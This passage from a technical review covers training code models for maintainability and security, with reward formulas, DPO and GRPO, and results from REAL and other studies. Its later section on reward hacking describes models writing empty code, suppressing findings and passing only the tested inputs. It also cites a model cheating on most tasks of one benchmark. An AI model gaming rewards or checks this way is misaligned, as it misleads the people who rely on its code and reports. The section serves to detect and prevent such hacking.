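The filter favours easy tasks, though. By the earlier estimate, about 53% of Qwen3-235B's correct programs for Easy tasks would have no SonarQube maintainability findings, compared with 9% for Hard tasks. If the two groups had equal numbers of correct programs before filtering, about 85% of the training data would be solutions to Easy tasks. Keeping the cleanest passing program for each task, even if it has a few findings, avoids this.

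A team can also clean existing training data. SmellCC, one of the techniques Kadam reviewed, uses a language model to refactor the smelly programs in a training set before another model learns from them. Its developers reported that the trained model's code had 61% fewer SonarQube smells than after training on the original programs. The refactored programs need testing before they are used for training, since models often break working code when they remove findings.

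### Preference training on pairs

Preference training teaches the model to favour one of two programs for the same task. If both pass the tests, the preferred program is the one with fewer findings. The original and repaired versions of `read_numbers` would make a good pair, provided the tests also caught the shared default list.

A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let Δ be the change in the logarithm of a program's probability since training began. For each pair, training lowers the loss

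$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta_{\text{cleaner}} - \Delta_{\text{other}})}\right)$$

where β sets how strongly training responds to the difference. Both changes are zero at the start, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, if Δ rises to 2 for the cleaner program and falls to −3 for the other, the loss drops to 0.47. It drops by the same amount if the two values are −3 and −8, although the model has then become less likely to write either program. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model now writes the cleaner version.

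Pairs also need to differ mainly in quality. If the cleaner program is usually shorter, the model may learn just to write less. In security pairs, the safe and unsafe programs may differ by only a few words, such as a call that makes input safe. Kadam notes that a loss over the whole program dilutes this difference, so several methods apply the loss only to the words that changed.

### Reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages

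In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs during training, a formula assigns each one a reward, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), an early example, used a compiler's static analysis as feedback because most real code lacks extensive unit tests.

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several programs for the same task. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which applies the method to formal specifications, gives the advantage of sample k as

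$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r_k is the sample's reward, r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every sample has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

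### Four reward formulas

Suppose a model writes four programs for one task. The table shows each program's reward under four formulas, with its advantage in brackets.

| Program | Average of tests and cleanliness | Same average, with a test gate | 1 if correct and clean, otherwise 0 | Test gate, minus 0.1 per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, no findings | 0.50 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.98) |
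| Passes half the tests, no findings | 0.75 (+1.73) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.98) |
| Correct, one finding | 0.50 (−0.58) | 0.50 (+1.00) | 0 (0) | 0.90 (+1.23) |
| Correct, three findings | 0.50 (−0.58) | 0.50 (+1.00) | 0 (0) | 0.70 (+0.74) |

The first formula gives 0.5 × the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 if the program has no findings. A program that does nothing therefore gets the same reward as a correct program with one finding. Worse, a program that fails half the tests gets the highest reward, so training would push the model towards it and away from both correct programs.

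Lowering the weight on cleanliness has limited effect. Unless that weight is below about 9%, a wrong program that passes 90% of the tests and has no findings still scores higher than a correct one with a single finding. A test gate prevents this at any weight.

Requiring both correctness and zero findings causes the opposite problem. No program in the example meets the requirement, so all the advantages are zero, even though two programs are correct. This would happen often with a long list of rules. Qwen3-235B's correct programs averaged 5.19 Pylint findings on Easy tasks. If those findings were scattered at random, only 0.6% of programs would have none, and 96% of groups of eight correct programs would contain no clean program. With a shorter list that produced 0.5 findings per program, fewer than 0.1% of groups would contain no clean program. Programs for the same task tend to share faults,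 so the real share of such groups would be higher.

The last formula rewards both correct programs but gives the cleaner one a higher reward. The reward for a correct program should have a floor, for example 0.5, so that a correct program with many findings always scores higher than a wrong one. This formula also gives no signal on tasks that no sample solves. A team can give failing programs partial credit for the tests they pass, as long as that credit always stays below the floor.

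When every sample in a group passes the tests, dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial finding push the model as hard as a failed test would, however small the finding's penalty. Suppose three of four programs earn 1 and the fourth earns 0 because it fails the tests. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the fourth program instead passes but loses 0.02 for one style finding, the advantages are almost exactly the same. Leaving out the division keeps the penalties in proportion.

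The reward also needs a sensible way to count findings. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) converts Pylint's overall score into a reward between 0 and 1 for programs that parse. By default, that score is 10 minus 10 times the number of findings per statement, with each error counted as five findings. A program with two style findings in ten statements scores 8, and adding ten useless statements with no findings raises the score to 9. A penalty for each finding removes this incentive to pad but favours short programs, which is another reason for the test gate. Checking only that a program parses is much weaker, since a function that does nothing also parses.

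### REAL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe REAL, the clearest experiment with a reward that combines unit tests and static analysis findings. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

For security, REAL uses its own detectors for 18 kinds of weakness, written after CodeQL proved unexpectedly ineffective on its tasks. The detectors mostly trace untrusted input to dangerous operations, and they are designed to miss few flaws, even if that means more false alarms. For maintainability, REAL uses mypy, which reports missing type declarations and mismatched types but covers only a small part of what makes code maintainable.

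The reward for a program that runs is

$$r = \alpha \times \text{clean} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{share of tests passed}$$

where "clean" is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. A program that does not run gets −1. REAL averages the two parts, which makes α = 0.5 and the formula the same as the first one in the table above. It uses PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group.

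Yao and colleagues first tried rewarding quality alone. The model learned to write empty code or comments, which had no findings and did nothing. They then compared all three rewards on separate test tasks: 164 from SecCodePLT+, a security benchmark; 85 from SafeSQL, which covers database queries; and 519 from APPS+, a set of programming problems checked with mypy. These are the results for the largest model:

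| Benchmark | Reward in training | Passes tests | Passes detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | No training | 29.88% | 39.02% | 10.98% |
| | Tests only | 78.05% | 34.76% | 28.66% |
| | Detector only | 34.15% | 83.54% | 28.66% |
| | Both | 75.61% | 82.93% | 61.59% |
| SafeSQL | No training | 64.71% | 88.24% | 58.82% |
| | Tests only | 87.06% | 5.88% | 3.53% |
| | Detector only | 63.53% | 100% | 63.53% |
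| | Both | 85.88% | 100% | 85.88% |
| APPS+ | No training | 58.96% | 15.80% | 10.79% |
| | Tests only | 66.67% | 15.03% | 12.14% |
| | Detector only | 56.45% | 94.41% | 54.14% |
| | Both | 66.67% | 92.29% | 62.04% |

The SafeSQL results are the best argument for including findings in the reward. Training on tests alone made the model much better at returning the right data, but the share of programs that passed the detector fell from 88.24% to 5.88%. The smaller models also ended below 9%. Inserting user input directly into a query may have been an easy way to pass the tests, which did not penalise it. Adding the detector to the reward prevented this, though the model solved one fewer of the 85 tasks.

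The collapse under a detector-only reward was less general than the early experiment suggests. On APPS+, the smallest model's pass rate fell from 19.65% to 4.43%, while 99.81% of its programs passed the detector. The largest model's pass rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. A larger model may take longer to learn the shortcut, or training may push it toward the shortcut less when it can already write working code that satisfies the detector.

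REAL also worked well without a test gate, despite the faults of its formula, perhaps because the model learned to write clean code before correct code. In one example from training, a small model first wrote a query that was unsafe and wrong, then one that was safe but had the wrong logic, and finally one that was safe and correct. Yao and colleagues report that the quality reward levelled off before the test reward did. Once nearly every program is clean, the remaining differences in reward come from the tests. This is unlikely with a long list of style rules that the model keeps breaking.

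### What REAL's detectors leave open

Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors they used in the reward, so the 100% on SafeSQL shows that the detector found no flaws but doesn't prove that the code had none. Both security benchmarks include safety tests that could have served as a held-out measure, but the researchers used them as an alternative reward and scored both sets of models with the detector. On SecCodePLT+, the largest model passed the detector 82.93% of the time after training on the detector and 46.95% after training on the safety tests. This comparison favours the model trained on the detector, because the detector was also used for scoring. That model also passed more functional tests, 75.61% against 63.41%, and scoring with the detector cannot explain that difference.

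The detector may also raise false alarms. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest model on safe reference solutions to the SecCodePLT+ tasks. It passed 86.59% of the functional tests but passed the detector's checks only 51.22% of the time. Either the model copied the references' logic without their safety measures, or the detector flags a good deal of safe code. In the second case, a model trained on the detector's findings may learn needless precautions. Running the detector on the reference solutions would help show which explanation is right.

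Kadam tested REAL more independently. After reproducing REAL's original detector result to within 0.2 points, Kadam retrained Gemma 4 31B with REAL's method and scored it on other benchmarks. The next table also includes SmellCC and PurpCode. PurpCode trains a model on safety rules, then uses GRPO with rewards from analysers, tests and a learned verifier.

| Gemma 4 31B | Calls | Flagged by a security detector | Working and secure (CWEval) | Pylint score (out of 10) | HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
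|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 32.59% | 47.85% | 6.83 | 93.83% |
| Untrained, best of 2 | 2 | 27.30% | 55.40% | 7.45 | 90.60% |
| Untrained, best-of-n | 4.19 | 26.55% | 57.07% | 7.69 | 89.97% |
| SmellCC | 1 | 32.41% | 48.11% | 7.21 | 92.92% |
| REAL | 1 | 26.39% | 54.38% | 7.59 | 87.94% |
| PurpCode | 1 | 20.40% | 56.54% | 6.61 | 91.28% |

REAL and PurpCode produced working, secure code with one call about as often as the untrained model did with two. The typical margin of error on CWEval is about six points, so PurpCode's gain over a single untrained call is fairly clear and REAL's is borderline. Training on security findings can therefore improve scores on a benchmark that runs the code.

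The detector still overstates the benefit. PurpCode's code triggered it less often than code from any of the other 65 techniques compared. Best-of-n's code triggered it far more often, but best-of-n produced slightly more code that was both working and secure. PurpCode's Pylint score was also lower than the untrained model's, which measuring only security would not have shown.

### Three methods on the same models

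Kadam also trained the two Gemma 4 models with each of the three methods, using both tests and analyser findings each time. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, rewarded programs that passed the tests and had no findings. All the trained models then used best-of-4, so the fair comparison is with the untrained models using best-of-4.

| | Untrained, best-of-4 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
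|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines, 31B | 19.23 | 16.73 | 15.08 | 12.93 |
| Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines, 26B-A4B | 20.65 | 18.08 | 16.68 | 13.96 |
| LLM judge's score (1–5), 31B | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| LLM judge's score (1–5), 26B-A4B | 4.27 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.44 |
| Working and secure (CWEval), 31B | 55.42% | 53.67% | 54.76% | 56.24% |
| Working and secure (CWEval), 26B-A4B | 50.38% | 55.80% | 56.44% | 53.21% |
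| HumanEval+, 31B | 94.01% | 87.38% | 85.47% | 88.34% |
| HumanEval+, 26B-A4B | 86.38% | 88.67% | 90.46% | 92.85% |

Reinforcement learning produced 6.30 and 6.69 fewer maintainability findings per 1,000 lines than best-of-4 on the two models, the largest reduction of the three methods. It was also the only method that still had fewer of these findings than best-of-n with 16 calls. Programs were about as long as before on the 31B model and slightly longer on the other, so shorter programs do not explain the reduction. The reduction amounts to about one finding for every five programs.

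The held-out measures hardly changed. No difference on CWEval or BaxBench, the two benchmarks for working, secure code, exceeded the margin of error. Human raters scored code from reinforcement learning 0.07 points higher than code from best-of-4, with a margin of error of 0.26. The 26B-A4B model's judge score, however, rose by 0.17, more than its margin of 0.06, so readability may have improved slightly. A single call to the same model produced working, secure code 47.28% of the time before any training and 47.43% after reinforcement learning.

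Training still looks better than the analyser loop for readability. On the 31B model, the loop left fewer findings, but the judge rated its code 0.57 points below the code from reinforcement learning.

On HumanEval+, all three methods lowered the 31B model's score by more than the margin of error, while reinforcement learning clearly raised the other model's score. The 31B model started near the maximum score, on problems it had probably seen in training. On newer LiveCodeBench problems and on contests held after training, none of the trained models differed clearly from best-of-4. Small losses would fit within the margins of error, so a team still has reason to run its own correctness tests.

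The six training runs cost $2,232 and used 634 hours of GPU time. That is cheap for a team that generates a lot of code and must satisfy a particular analyser, but a poor investment if the aim is code that people find easier to read, since best-of-4 did nearly as well without training.

### Adding learned judges to the reward

Tests and analyser rules can't detect a misleading name, so some developers add a learned model to the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends basing rewards on running the code wherever possible. It describes Posterior-GRPO, which uses a preference score from a reasoning model only when the code works. A team could reward readability in the same way, so that a persuasive explanation or tidy layout earns nothing if the program fails.

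A test gate does not remove the judge's biases. If a judge scores longer code higher, the longest correct program will get the highest reward, and GRPO will reinforce it even when the judge's scores are close. GRPO also tends to lengthen responses itself, especially wrong ones, according to work Kadam cites. Kadam found no study of code that controls for length when a judge's readability score is the reward. Simple precautions would be to compare programs of similar length and to have a different judge, and preferably people, evaluate the result.

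Complexity scores can also be used to weight training examples rather than to reward quality. *CVeDRL* (2026), which trains a model to check code with unit tests, estimates each program's difficulty from its Halstead complexity and maintainability index, then gives harder programs more weight in training. This gives the model no reason to write code that scores well, but it mostly favors long programs because both scores depend heavily on size.

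### Detecting and preventing reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. REAL's empty programs were easy to spot. Subtler cases include hiding findings, choosing vague types that turn off checks, and writing code that handles the tested inputs without solving the problem. A test gate cannot stop that last case. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect it, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

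Before training, the team should test the reward on deliberately bad programs, including one that does nothing, one padded with useless lines and one that suppresses its findings. Each should earn less than a correct program that has a few findings but none of these faults. The model must not have access to the tests or the analyser's settings, and programs with new suppression comments should get no credit for quality. It also helps to leave out rules that an automatic formatter can satisfy, because the model gains nothing useful by learning them.

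During training, the team should save the model at regular checkpoints and track several signals on tasks that are not in the training set.

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on hidden tests | It stalls or falls while the pass rate on the training tests rises |
| Security tests and blind human ratings | They stay flat or get worse while findings fall |
| Program length, comments, suppressions and vague types | Any of them changes sharply |
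| Share of groups with identical rewards | It stays high, so the model is learning from few tasks |
| KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point | It rises while held-out results get worse |

A group's rewards can be identical for reasons unrelated to quality. In *TLA-Prover*, every sample hit the limit of 768 tokens (pieces of text) and got the minimum reward, so training stopped making progress. The researchers fixed this by training the model to repair broken specifications, because some repairs succeeded and others did not. They advise checking how much rewards vary at each step, since the loss curve may not show the problem.

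KL divergence is worth monitoring during training. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), most gains came in the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model later performed worse as its KL divergence rose. The paper attributes this decline to overfitting to superficial patterns that earn high rewards. Many training methods, including REAL, subtract a small penalty for KL divergence, which slows this drift but can't correct a bad reward.

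The held-out set has to be large enough to show a real decline. An early version of *TLA-Prover* used six problems, which gave a standard error of about 20 percentage points. *TLA-Prover* later used 30 problems, but with a pass rate near 50% the standard error would still be about nine points. Using 300 tasks would reduce it to about three.

Someone should also read a random sample of high-reward programs at each checkpoint. If 5% of them exploit the reward, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. When the team finds such a program, it should correct the reward and resume from a checkpoint that predates the behaviour, because further training with the old reward would reinforce it. The team should also keep one set of tasks unused until training ends, because if it chooses among many checkpoints by their held-out scores, the winning score will be slightly too high.
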